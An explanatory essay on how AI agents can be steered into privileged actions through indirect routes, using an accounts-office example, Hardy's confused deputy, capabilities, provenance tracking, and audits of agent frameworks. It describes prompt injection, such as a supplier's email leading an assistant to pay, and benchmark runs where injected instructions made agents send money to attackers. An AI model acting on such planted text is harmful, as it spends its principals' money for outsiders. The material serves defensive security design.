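# Indirect routes to privileged actions in AI agent systems, and review based on who is asking

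## Requests, permissions and review in an agent system

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's written instructions, such as to send an email or pay a bill. Some actions are privileged, meaning that only certain parties may cause them, and organisations usually require a check before them. The check can be a rule, another model or a person. It counts as review if it can stop the action before the action takes effect.

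Much review depends on who is asking, though a check can also look at what the action does. Checking who is asking works well when the requester is also the party that wants the action done. In an agent system these are often different parties, because someone who lacks a permission can get the action done through a component that has it, such as a connected tool, a second agent or a changed setting. If the reviewer can't see who initiated the action, the path is an indirect route.

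The example is a small accounts office with an ordinary setup. Ana is a clerk who may read invoices but not pay them. She works with an AI assistant that serves the whole office. Some of her colleagues approve payments, so the assistant holds a credential (a secret that a service accepts as proof of identity) for the payments service. It can also call a finance subagent, a second agent that handles payment work. The assistant's settings file determines which of its actions need someone's approval. A supplier outside the company can send the assistant email.

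### Principals, permissions and authority

Access control vocabulary is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A permission is a form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. An access control list names the principals that may have access to an object. The paper compares protection to a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who admits visitors only if something they possess matches something he knows.

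The office's direct permissions fit in a small table, which security researchers call an access matrix.

| | Invoices | Payments service | Assistant's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | none | send |
| The assistant | read | pay | read |
| The supplier | none | none | send |

Each column is the access control list for one object. The list for the payments service names only the assistant. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain that real lists name coarse, stable principals such as user accounts because someone has to keep the names current, which is hard when programs start and stop all day. The payments list has no entry for "the assistant, while it works for Ana". Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal that several individuals may use a protection group. The assistant's payments account is one of these, so a log that records only the account will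 attribute every payment to the assistant, regardless of who requested it.

Every cell in the table is correct, but the table is a poor guide to what Ana can bring about. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to objects it can access directly, while its authority covers all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a system's password file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob now has authority to read the file without having permission to, and neither of them has broken a rule. His authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as her two permissions, so he loses it if she stops forwarding the text, even though no permission has changed.

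Authority is much harder to establish than permission because it depends on behaviour. An administrator can look up Bob's current permissions, but to find his authority she has to trace every chain of permitted contact between him and the file. Even then, the permissions alone give her only an outer bound. Bob cannot get at the file by any overt means if no chain exists, but he might if one does. She can tighten the bound only by learning how the programs along the chain behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both notions for a small programming language, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it could do eventually.

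A chain exists for Ana because she is allowed to write to the assistant and the assistant is allowed to pay. She may therefore be able to pay an invoice, depending on how a language model behaves. One might answer such a question for Alice by reading source code, but nobody can determine the model's behaviour that way.

Authority also includes the power to change the rules. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever reach a given file, Saltzer and Schroeder would check whether he has access, then whether he may change the file's access list, then whether he may change who may change that list, and so on. Most of their paper deals only with direct access. They called this "perhaps the chief defect" of their approach, because they could find no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently.

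Two of their design principles come up often in work on agents. Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Miller and Shapiro noticed that this could mean either least permission or least authority, which can differ enormously. Ana's own account satisfies least permission, but whether she satisfies least authority depends on the assistant.

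Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every access to every object at the moment of use. Designers should therefore distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier decision, since someone's authority may have changed in the meantime. They also need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is harder when agents act on people's behalf. The payments service can check every call and establish beyond doubt that it came from the assistant. If Ana prompted the call, that check correctly identifies the assistant as the source but doesn't identify Ana.

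Most software gets its permissions through what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which they define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open for anyone who is allowed through. Under ordinary Unix file permissions, for example, a program names a file without stating which permission it is relying on, and the attempt succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

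Miller and Shapiro illustrate the drawback of ambient authority by comparing two ways of copying a file. In one, the user gives a copying program two file names. The program has to look up the names itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might have named, and it therefore runs with all of the user's authority over files. In the other, the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands the program the open connections, and the program needs no other access for that job. Such a connection is close to what security researchers call a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and authorises its use. (This sense is unrelated to what an AI system can do.) Ambient authority is most awkward for a program that works for several parties at once, like the compiler in Norm Hardy's 1988 story of the confused deputy or the assistant in the accounts office.

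### One tool call

A language model produces text, which other software has to turn into actions. Usually the model writes a tool call, a structured request that this software carries out. Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic describes in *What is Model Context Protocol?* as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world instead of just reading from it.

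In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application the user works in. It coordinates the model, enforces security policy and handles the user's decisions about authorisation. The host contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and the servers offer the tools.

Suppose one of Ana's colleagues, who is allowed to approve payments, asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the payments service offers its tools through an MCP server. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows this list to vary with the authorisation sent with the request, so a server can leave out tools that the caller has no right to use.

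The host then gives the model these definitions along with the colleague's request. The model writes a call with the tool's name and its arguments, here an invoice number, an amount and an account to pay. The model does nothing else, and its call is only a proposal at this point, so no money has moved.

The host then decides whether to carry out the request, so this is the natural place for review. The specification requires access controls on the server ("MUST"), but only recommends ("SHOULD") that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before contacting the server. A host can therefore comply with the protocol and still run the payment without asking anyone. Tools may also carry annotations describing their behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted, so a reviewer cannot rely on an untrusted server's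 label that a tool is harmless.

If the host goes ahead with the call, the client sends the server the tool's name, the arguments and the stored credential. MCP has no protocol-level session, so credentials are sent with each request. The server checks the credential, makes the payment and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The model may write further calls based on that result.

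If Ana types the same sentence, the payments service receives the same tool name, arguments and credential as before, unless the host stops the call. Ana is the originator, the party whose wish or text set the action in motion. The assistant is the requester, the principal that the payments service treats as making the request. In the general situation that Surapani and colleagues describe, the actor that chooses an action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four distinct entities. The service could look Ana up and refuse the call if the credential were issued for her personally, but it cannot identify her from one that the whole office shares.

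The service also can't find out who asked by reading the conversation, because MCP's design keeps the full history with the host and gives each server only the context it needs. This is clearly right for privacy, since a payments tool doesn't need the rest of Ana's chat. But it means that only the host has access to both who asked and what is about to happen. If the host never compares the two, a server further down the line is poorly placed to do it.

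The Model Context Protocol specification's advice on handles resembles complete mediation. Handles are identifiers that a server gives out so that a later call can refer to, say, the same shopping basket. According to the documentation, "A handle is a name, not a capability," and a server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorisation against the handle every time. This is sound practice, but it doesn't address Ana's case, because the caller that passes the check is the assistant.

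### Subagents, settings files and prompt injection

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of a task. It may have its own memory and credentials. Surapani and colleagues warn that each subagent can add a trust boundary and another opportunity for authority to drift. When the office assistant hands a payment to the finance subagent, there is one more agent between Ana and the payments service.

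Configuration files determine which actions need approval. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead. A settings file can select a session's starting mode, but settings files inside a project cannot turn on the automatic mode or a separate mode that skips most checks.

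Prompt injection is text that an agent reads in a source such as a web page or an email and treats as an instruction. It is hard to keep out of an inbox, for example, because the assistant needs permission to read the inbox and anyone with the address can send text to it. If a sentence in the supplier's email leads the assistant to make a payment, the supplier is the originator, and the payments service again receives an ordinary request from the assistant.

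### Side channels, covert channels and alternative paths

People who design safeguards may call such a route a side channel, meaning an alternative path to a privileged action. Elsewhere in computer security, the term has another, much better established sense. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, it covers attacks that infer a secret from the way a program runs, such as its execution time, its memory use or the power its hardware draws. The secret is typically a cryptographic key. Ana and the supplier obtain a payment, and need not learn any secret to do so.

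Lampson (1973) coined the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* for channels "not intended for information transfer at all". The paper asks how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. A program might, for example, vary how heavily it loads the machine while a second program measures the slowdown and decodes a message from it. The sender cooperates, unlike the victim of a timing attack, but in both cases information escapes.

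Indirect routes don't require such ingenuity, because every message travels along a connection that somebody built for that kind of message: Ana's chat window, the supplier's email, or the assistant's link to the payments service. Miller and Shapiro call this overt causation, and they set aside covert and side channels to study it alone.

The closest standard term is probably *Unprotected Alternate Channel*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. It describes a product that protects its primary channel but gives another channel less protection. A settings file that anyone can edit would qualify, because it is an unguarded way around a guarded channel. The supplier's email fits less well, because it leads to the same payments tool as the colleague's request, and the service checks the assistant's credential just as strictly in both cases.

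## The confused deputy

Programs that act with their own permissions at someone else's request caused trouble long before language models did. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He already knew about capabilities and liked them, but this incident persuaded him that a secure system needs them.

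### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The company kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

The staff also wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, which was in SYSX too. They built that file's name into the compiler. To let the compiler write to STAT no matter who ran it, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its home directory. The license covered all of SYSX, although the compiler needed only one file there.

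SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every check worked as designed. The compiler was the requester, and it was allowed to write in SYSX. The user, who was the originator, was not, but the operating system never checked the user's permissions for the file.

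### Repairs that fall short

Hardy rejects three ways the compiler could have checked the file name before using it. Refusing names in other directories would break a useful feature, since people often want their output elsewhere. Refusing names in SYSX would block anyone with proper access who wanted output there, and nobody had thought of the name SYSX when the output code was written. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

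Narrowing the compiler's licence would not have solved the problem. If the staff had licensed it to write only to STAT, the billing file would have survived, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy notes that STAT needs protection too. For this reason, the security researcher Alan Karp insists in Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026) that least privilege solves other problems but not this one. Least privilege does limit the damage a confused deputy can do. Karp also objects to having the deputy look up what the requester may do, because merely knowing someone's permissions can violate a policy or even a privacy law.

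According to Hardy, the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. To notice this in time, the staff would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it wasn't clear what they should change. The operating system's rules were also hard to manage. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, it took fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new clause that allowed more access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked.

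Tymshare eventually added a system call for what Hardy calls switching hats. The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and the call let it specify which one it was using. It would use the user's authority to open the debugging file, so a request to open BILL would fail, as it should. This fixed the compiler, but some applications needed more than two hats. Programs also had authority over things other than files, to which the call didn't obviously extend, and the changes spread through the system.

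*Stack Inspection* describes a later fix that takes the choice of whose authority to use away from the program. It checks the whole chain of callers and permits an action only if every program in the chain has the right to it. At Tymshare, the user had no right to write to BILL or STAT, so this check would have protected BILL but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics in STAT. The full method therefore lets trusted code override the check for a chosen permission and take responsibility for the result. The compiler's programmer would still have had to decide whose authority should count for each access.

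### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy noticed that the system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorise the writing. The user supplied the name of the debugging file, while the permission could come from anywhere. A capability combines the file's name with the permission to write to it.

In Hardy's solution, the compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses that capability to write the debugging output and its own to write to STAT. The user cannot direct the output to BILL because he has no capability for BILL to pass on. The compiler doesn't have to inspect file names and needs no information about the user's permissions.

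In a 2009 message to a web standards mailing list, Miller states two conditions a request must meet for a system to avoid confused deputies. Only permissions the requester holds may count towards the request, and of those, only the ones the requester chose to include. The compiler's request to open BILL met the first condition, because the compiler held the licence, but failed the second, because the system applied the licence without the compiler choosing it.

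Hardy reports that his and his colleagues' capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because one mechanism replaced several others. His colleagues had worried that a system with many capabilities would use up its storage keeping track of them.

Cross-site request forgery is a well-known version of the same problem on the web. When someone logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user. The browser attaches the cookie to every request it sends to that site, including requests triggered by pages on other sites. Because the cookie is valid, the site carries out the request, and the user may never know. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because the browser works for both the user and the pages the user visits, and cannot indicate which of them a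 request is for.

The most popular defence is to put an unguessable secret in the site's own forms and reject any request without it. A page on another site doesn't have the secret, so it can't construct an acceptable request. The secret works rather like a capability, because the request has to include the authority to make it. *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues more generally that access lists cannot give correct decisions once more than two principals are involved, because the information needed for the decision gets lost as messages pass from one principal to the next.

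### A condition for AI agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem for agents. They represent permissions as a set of pairs, R, in which the pair (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. Suppose that a user whose identity the system has confirmed starts a task, and that the agent then accesses some target. The agent is a confused deputy if

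(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In a confused deputy problem, the user lacks permission for the target, but the agent has it and acts at the user's request. For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent answers, it has used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

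Ana's case meets the condition because she isn't allowed to use the payments service but the assistant is. If she asks for a payment and the assistant makes it, the assistant is a confused deputy. If a colleague who is allowed to approve payments asks for the same thing, the first half of the condition is false and there is no problem. The payments service can't distinguish these cases, but the host could if it had a record of who was typing and what each person was allowed to do.

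Taken literally, the formula is too broad because it also covers intended behaviour. The staff intended Hardy's compiler to write to a statistics file whenever someone ran it, even though the user had no right to touch that file. Many useful services exist to do things for people that those people aren't allowed to do directly. Applying the formula therefore requires a judgement about whose permissions the agent should have been using, which Siu and colleagues describe in words but don't include in the formula. The accounts office has to make that judgement too. If it wants the assistant to pay the electricity bill whenever anyone sends a reminder, Ana's reminder isn't an attack.

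The formula is also too narrow in one respect, because it requires a user whose identity the system has confirmed, and the supplier who writes to the assistant's inbox is not one. Siu and colleagues treat that case separately as indirect prompt injection, which requires that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action doesn't serve the task the user authorised. They include the second requirement because people often want an agent to follow outside text. For instance, if the user asks for help with a recipe from a website, the agent should use the oven temperature in the recipe.

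Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that an attacker manipulates through injected content, and sums it up as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues also include injected text, and list three differences from the operating-system case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, subagents and services instead of a single machine. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas the compiler received it as an explicit argument.

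The broader usage is more practical for designing a check on payments, because the service is missing the same information whether Ana or the supplier prompted the call.

### Impersonation, theft, Trojan horses and insiders

An impersonator gets past a checker by being mistaken for someone else, so better identification can stop him. It doesn't help with a confused deputy, because the checker has already identified the requester correctly. The two are harder to tell apart in systems where one program can act for another only by assuming its identity, which Karp says is common among small services that call each other. Suppose the office assistant signs in to the payments service as Ana's colleague whenever it makes a payment. If Ana asks for a payment, the log will wrongly show that her colleague asked for it, as it might after an impersonation. But this is still a confused deputy, because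 Ana never pretended to be anyone else. Giving the assistant its own account would correct the log but wouldn't stop the payment.

*Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft as a separate threat, in which an attacker copies a credential out of an agent or tool and uses it elsewhere. One way to distinguish it from a confused deputy is to ask what would happen if the owner replaced the credential. This would lock out a thief, but the assistant would use its new credential for the next misguided payment. Cross-site request forgery is a hard case because the attacker benefits from the user's cookie without seeing it. By the replacement test, it is a confused deputy problem, since a user who logs out and back in gets a new cookie, which the browser attaches just as automatically.

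Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem". A Trojan horse is a program that misuses the authority of the person who runs it. At Tymshare the roles were reversed, since the compiler was not malicious and the person who ran it did the damage. Both problems can occur in one incident. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that places a proper order through a tool that an attacker has altered. The tool redirects the order and returns a false confirmation, so it is a Trojan horse. If the false result then leads the agent to spend more money through an unaltered tool, the agent has become a confused deputy for the attacker. Removing the altered tool would end the incident, but the unaltered tool would still accept the same kind of call from the agent.

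An insider can abuse a permission without using a deputy. If Ana's colleague approves a friend's fake invoice, the system correctly finds that the colleague may approve invoices, and knowing more about who is asking won't reveal the fraud. But suppose the colleague may approve payments only up to €1,000, while the assistant has no limit, and the colleague asks it to pay €5,000. The assistant is a confused deputy if the office recorded the limit as a permission, but if the limit appears only in the staff handbook, the colleague is an insider abusing a permission. Whether a case involves a confused deputy can therefore depend on how precisely an organisation has written down its permissions.

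An agent can also misuse a permission without being led to. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that looks through a user's medical records when asked only for recipes. They call this capability misuse (in the everyday sense of "capability") and distinguish it from the confused deputy because no user is borrowing the agent's permissions.

### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

Miller and colleagues make the best-known case that capabilities avoid confused deputies. Their argument relies on a property they call "no designation without authority", which means that a program cannot refer to a resource without also conveying the authority to use it. They argue that in a system with this property, the common attack of naming a resource the attacker isn't supposed to access "simply cannot occur". Access lists can't have this property because they always keep names and permissions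 separate.

They are more cautious about systems that only remove ambient authority. Requiring a program to choose which permission to use for each action helps, but a program that tries every permission until one works is as easy to confuse as before. The program has to keep track of what each permission is for. They add that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) tested the general claim mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They believed that nobody had formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks, so they began with a very small programming language. In this language, every piece of code runs on behalf of a principal and every memory location has an owner. Code may write to a location only if its principal ranks at least as high as the owner.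 The program under study has a gap that the attacker may fill with any code, which then runs at the attacker's rank. The attacker wants to change a given set of locations.

The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each of those locations and for any code the attacker supplies, at least one of two statements is true when the program finishes:

- The attacker had no control: any other code in the gap would have left the same value in that location.
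- The attacker needed no deputy: he could have written that value there himself, with his own authority.

Hardy's compiler fails on both counts, because the user determined what ended up in the billing file and could not have written it there himself.

Rajani and colleagues then gave the language two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks the rank of the code doing the writing, so the attack on the compiler succeeds. Under the capability rules, code cannot obtain a reference for writing to a location unless it is entitled to write there. The attack fails because the attacker has no such reference to the billing file to pass to the compiler.

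But the capability rules don't stop every attack. The simplest counterexample is a deputy that copies the contents of one location into another, when the attacker may write to the first but not the second. He controls what the deputy writes to the second by choosing what to put in the first, so the program fails the definition. Yet he hasn't passed the deputy a reference, because it had the one it needed from the start. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attack on a database through a web server that is allowed to write to it. In another example, the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on a yes or no that the attacker has set, without copying anything.

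They also found that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks if no trusted code starts with a reference to a protected location that the attacker cares about, and no such reference is already stored in memory. They acknowledge that this restriction makes the language useless for almost any practical purpose.

The definition needs one exception, for code that is meant to act on the user's input. A pay-per-use compiler, for example, has to base its bill on the user's program, so the user legitimately influences a billing file that he may not edit. A programmer can mark such code as endorsed, and the definition then excludes it. Somebody still has to decide which influences are acceptable before the definition can be applied.

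The disagreement is partly about what "confused deputy" means. Karp prefers the definition "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone ..." Nobody designates a resource for the copying deputy, so by this definition it isn't confused, and capabilities solve the problem. Rajani and colleagues' definition includes the copying deputy, so capabilities don't solve the problem as they define it. Their proof doesn't refute the narrower claim that capabilities stop people from naming resources they can't access. But an organisation that wants to protect its payments will care just as much about the copying deputy, because it loses money in both cases.

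Provenance tracking does better because it follows influence as well as references. Each value carries a label for the least trusted principal whose data went into it. Before each write, the system compares the labels on the value and the reference with the owner of the location being written to, and blocks the write if either label ranks too low. The check blocks the copying deputy's write because the 42 carries the attacker's label.

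The simpler version of the method labels only data that the program reads and copies, so it misses the deputy that acts on an untrusted yes or no without copying it. The 42 that this deputy writes is part of its own code, so it carries a trusted label. The full version also tracks when the program enters a branch because of untrusted data, and it labels everything the program writes inside that branch as influenced by that data.

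| What the attacker does | Do capabilities stop it? | Does tracking copied data stop it? | Does tracking all influence stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the deputy a reference to the protected location | yes | yes | yes |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies there | no | yes | yes |
| Sets a yes or no that decides what the deputy writes | no | no | yes |

Rajani and colleagues prove that the full version prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, endorsed code aside, without restricting how people write programs. It takes more work at run time and blocks some harmless programs. For example, it can halt a program that copies low-ranked data into a higher-ranked location even when the attacker has nowhere to insert code.

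### Agents steered by plain text

Capabilities would handle Ana's case quite well. If the assistant had no payment authority of its own and could pay only with a capability supplied by the person asking, it could not make a payment for Ana, because she would have no such capability to supply.

The supplier's email is different because a colleague has asked the assistant to handle the day's invoices and has given it what it needs to pay them. The email only has to affect the amount, the account number or the decision to pay, without passing the assistant any reference. Rajani and colleagues give examples in which capabilities fail to stop these kinds of influence.

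In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls all access through capabilities and whose code has machine-checked proofs. The tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Alhindi ran each of 249 attack cases three times. When the agent held capabilities for every function, 48% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 7% when it held only those that the user's task needed. The model tried 2,095 times to call a function that it had no capability for, and the kernel blocked every attempt.

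Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the task required. About half of them sent money to the attacker through a function that the agent needed to pay a bill. Alhindi notes that a capability for sending money does not specify who should receive it.

The 7% is probably optimistic. Alhindi chose each agent's capabilities from the benchmark's own reference solutions, whereas someone setting up a real assistant has to grant permissions before knowing what people will ask for. All the runs used one small model, GPT-4o mini, and another model might follow planted instructions more or less often. The restriction may also cause agents to complete fewer tasks. With no attack under way, the restricted agents completed 58% of tasks, against 68% for the unrestricted ones, though with only 37 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

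Alhindi also replaced the model with a hostile script that made every call the attacker wanted, which in effect made the agent a Trojan horse. The kernel stopped 73% of the attacks that had succeeded when the script held every capability. Capabilities limit the damage even if the attacker fully controls the model, which is an advantage over training the model to resist manipulation.

Two other papers reach compatible conclusions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes that agents act by writing programs, which a compiler checks for forbidden uses of capabilities before they run. The check is meant only to restrict what the program can do, and hostile text may still influence the agent that writes it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) deals with leaks, which Rajani and colleagues left aside. It proves that a monitor which checks capabilities, but ignores the content and quantity of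 the data, cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. For instance, if the assistant may email suppliers, checking that permission can't stop it from including confidential figures in the message.

A narrower capability would help with payments. It could authorise one payment of a fixed amount to an account the office already has on file, which would leave the email little to influence. But a person or system other than the assistant would have to set the amount and account, using information the supplier can't alter.

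Provenance is harder to track in a language model than in an ordinary program. In Rajani and colleagues' language, one can see which data went into a value and which branch the program took. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, and nobody can yet reliably trace which parts it depended on. The cautious approach is to treat the output as depending on all of it. Under that assumption, everything the assistant writes after reading the supplier's email carries the supplier's label, and a strict check would refuse all further payments, including those the colleague wanted.

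In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre repeats a rule with much the same effect: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is safe, but an assistant that followed it could never pay an invoice that arrived by email, and paying those invoices is a large part of its job. The office would have to endorse some uses of the email's contents, or separate the component that reads emails from the one that decides on payments, as some working provenance systems for agents do.

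David C argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" because it doesn't separate instructions from data. He therefore advises using ordinary, predictable software to constrain what the system can do, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

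## Review by requester and review by action

The predictable software that David C recommends has to decide which of an agent's actions to allow, and it can use only the information it receives. A review is in effect a function that takes some facts about a request and either allows or refuses it. *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (Abadi, Birrell and Wobber, 2005) describes conventional access control as a function whose inputs are the principal making the request, the object it concerns and the operation.

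For tool calls, it is useful to distinguish reviews by their inputs:

- f(requester): the verdict depends only on who makes the request.
- f(requester, tool name): the verdict also depends on which tool the requester wants to use.
- f(requester, tool name, argument values, target, context): the verdict depends on what this particular call would do.

A review is requester-based if it uses only the requester, or only the requester and the tool name. It is action-based if it also uses the argument values, the target and the context. For example, when the office assistant calls the payments tool, the argument values are the invoice number, the amount and the account to pay. The target is that bank account, and some facts about it are not in the call, such as whether it belongs to a supplier on file. The context is anything else that might matter, such as earlier payments that day or, if the host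 recorded it, the name of the person the assistant is working for.

Surapani and colleagues use a longer list of inputs, including the whole chain of principals, the delegated scope and evidence of where the request came from. Each extra input lets the review distinguish more cases, but only if someone supplies it reliably.

Conventional access control considers the object, but reviews of agents often ignore the target, probably partly because a tool is a much larger object than a file. Permission to write to a file covers that file, whereas permission to use the payments tool covers every bank account the service can reach, because the account to pay is just one of the tool's arguments.

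Checking the format of the arguments doesn't solve this. A framework may reject a call that has a word where the amount should be, but a thief's account number has the same format as a supplier's, so it would pass the check.

### Where existing designs fall

| Design | What the verdict depends on | Two requests that get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every update from a named bot | requester | a small fix and a major new version |
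| Roles | requester's role, kind of operation | refunds to two different customers |
| OAuth scopes | requester's token, kind of access | emails to a colleague and to a stranger |
| Tool allowlists | requester, tool name | payments to a supplier and to a thief |
| Merging only small updates to one named library | requester, library, size of update | two small updates with different code |

A role is a named set of permissions, such as "support assistant", that an administrator assigns to users. Surapani and colleagues object that such a role includes permissions that should vary with the customer, the state of the support ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

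OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one application use another on someone's behalf. The first application receives a token with one or more scopes, which are short labels for kinds of access. IETF's *RFC 9396*, a 2023 internet standard, explains that scopes are enough for a request to read someone's profile but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. It adds a way to describe such a request in detail. This brings OAuth much closer to action-based review, but an agent chooses its calls as it works, so it often doesn't know the details when it first asks for access.

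A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may use. Surapani and colleagues point out that shortening the list does not make the remaining tools less powerful.

Dependabot, a bot on the code-hosting site GitHub, proposes updates to the outside libraries a project uses. Each proposal is a pull request, which someone normally reviews before merging it into the project. GitHub publishes sample rules for automating these steps. One is an example of review by requester alone, because it approves any pull request that Dependabot opened in a given repository. Another merges a pull request automatically only if Dependabot opened it, it updates a particular library, and the update is a patch, the smallest kind of version change. For projects that test their pull requests, GitHub also advises requiring the tests to pass before a merge.

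Dependabot opens pull requests that bring in new code written by a library's publisher. A project that automatically approves all of them therefore places some trust in the publisher of every library it uses. Limiting the rule to patches for one library reduces the number of trusted publishers to one, but the rule still approves the code without examining it.

It can be unclear which account the rule should check. According to zizmor, a tool that scans GitHub automations for security flaws, many automations let trusted bots skip checks based on a field that names the last account to act, which may not be the account that triggered the automation. SonarSource, a code analysis company, warns that the last account to act may also not be the author of the change. GitHub's sample rules instead check which account opened the pull request. This identifies the requester better, but someone else still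 published the new code.

### Why designers check identity

One good reason identity checks are popular is that they are easy to audit. A manager can find out what a clerk may do by looking up the permissions attached to the clerk's roles. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) consider this critical for organisations that have to work out how much risk their employees' access creates.

The main alternative to roles in conventional systems is attribute-based access control, which grants or denies access based on facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances. Kuhn and colleagues note that, with n attributes, either approach may in the worst case need 2ⁿ rules or roles (1,024 for ten attributes). The approaches differ more in when the work has to be done. Roles take effort to design but are then easy to administer and review, while attribute rules are easy to set up but make it hard to analyse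 or change what a given user may do. NIST likewise describes attribute-based control as potentially easy to set up but complex to manage.

An identity check also has a definite result, since the name is either on the list or not. An action-based rule may depend on facts that are harder to establish, such as the purpose of a payment or whether an untrusted document influenced it. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the system can't supply these facts reliably, the rule will either block too many actions or rely on facts from the model it is meant to control.

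Identity checks are also fast. In *Delegation Without Trust*, checking a signed token and its restrictions took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A full content inspection by a second model in the authors' commercial product takes around 190 milliseconds, roughly 70,000 times as long. Some action-based review is very fast too, such as comparing an account number with a list. The larger burden is writing that list and keeping it current, whereas the office already has a list of its staff.

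Asking a person about each action avoids writing rules but uses up the person's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval requests. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but Anthropic also reports that people stop paying close attention over time. Many users also set up rules that always allow certain tools, which brings them back to review by requester and tool name.

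### An audit of three agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, libraries that pass a model's tool calls to the software that carries them out. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit treats LangChain and LangGraph, two closely related general-purpose frameworks, as one.

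The June 2026 audit examines specific versions of the code, and only for whether the framework checks by default that a tool call's particular argument values are authorised, after a model writes the call and before it takes effect. A check counts only if it is deterministic, meaning the same call always gets the same verdict, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three frameworks let developers limit which tools an agent is offered, but none has such a check by default.

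LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the form of its input, and then run it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but they can't rely on the functions' return values to stop it. The default setup has no human approval step, but developers can add one.

LlamaIndex checks that the requested tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an ordinary error to the model instead of treating the request as a security event. A person approves the call only if the tool's author has programmed an approval step.

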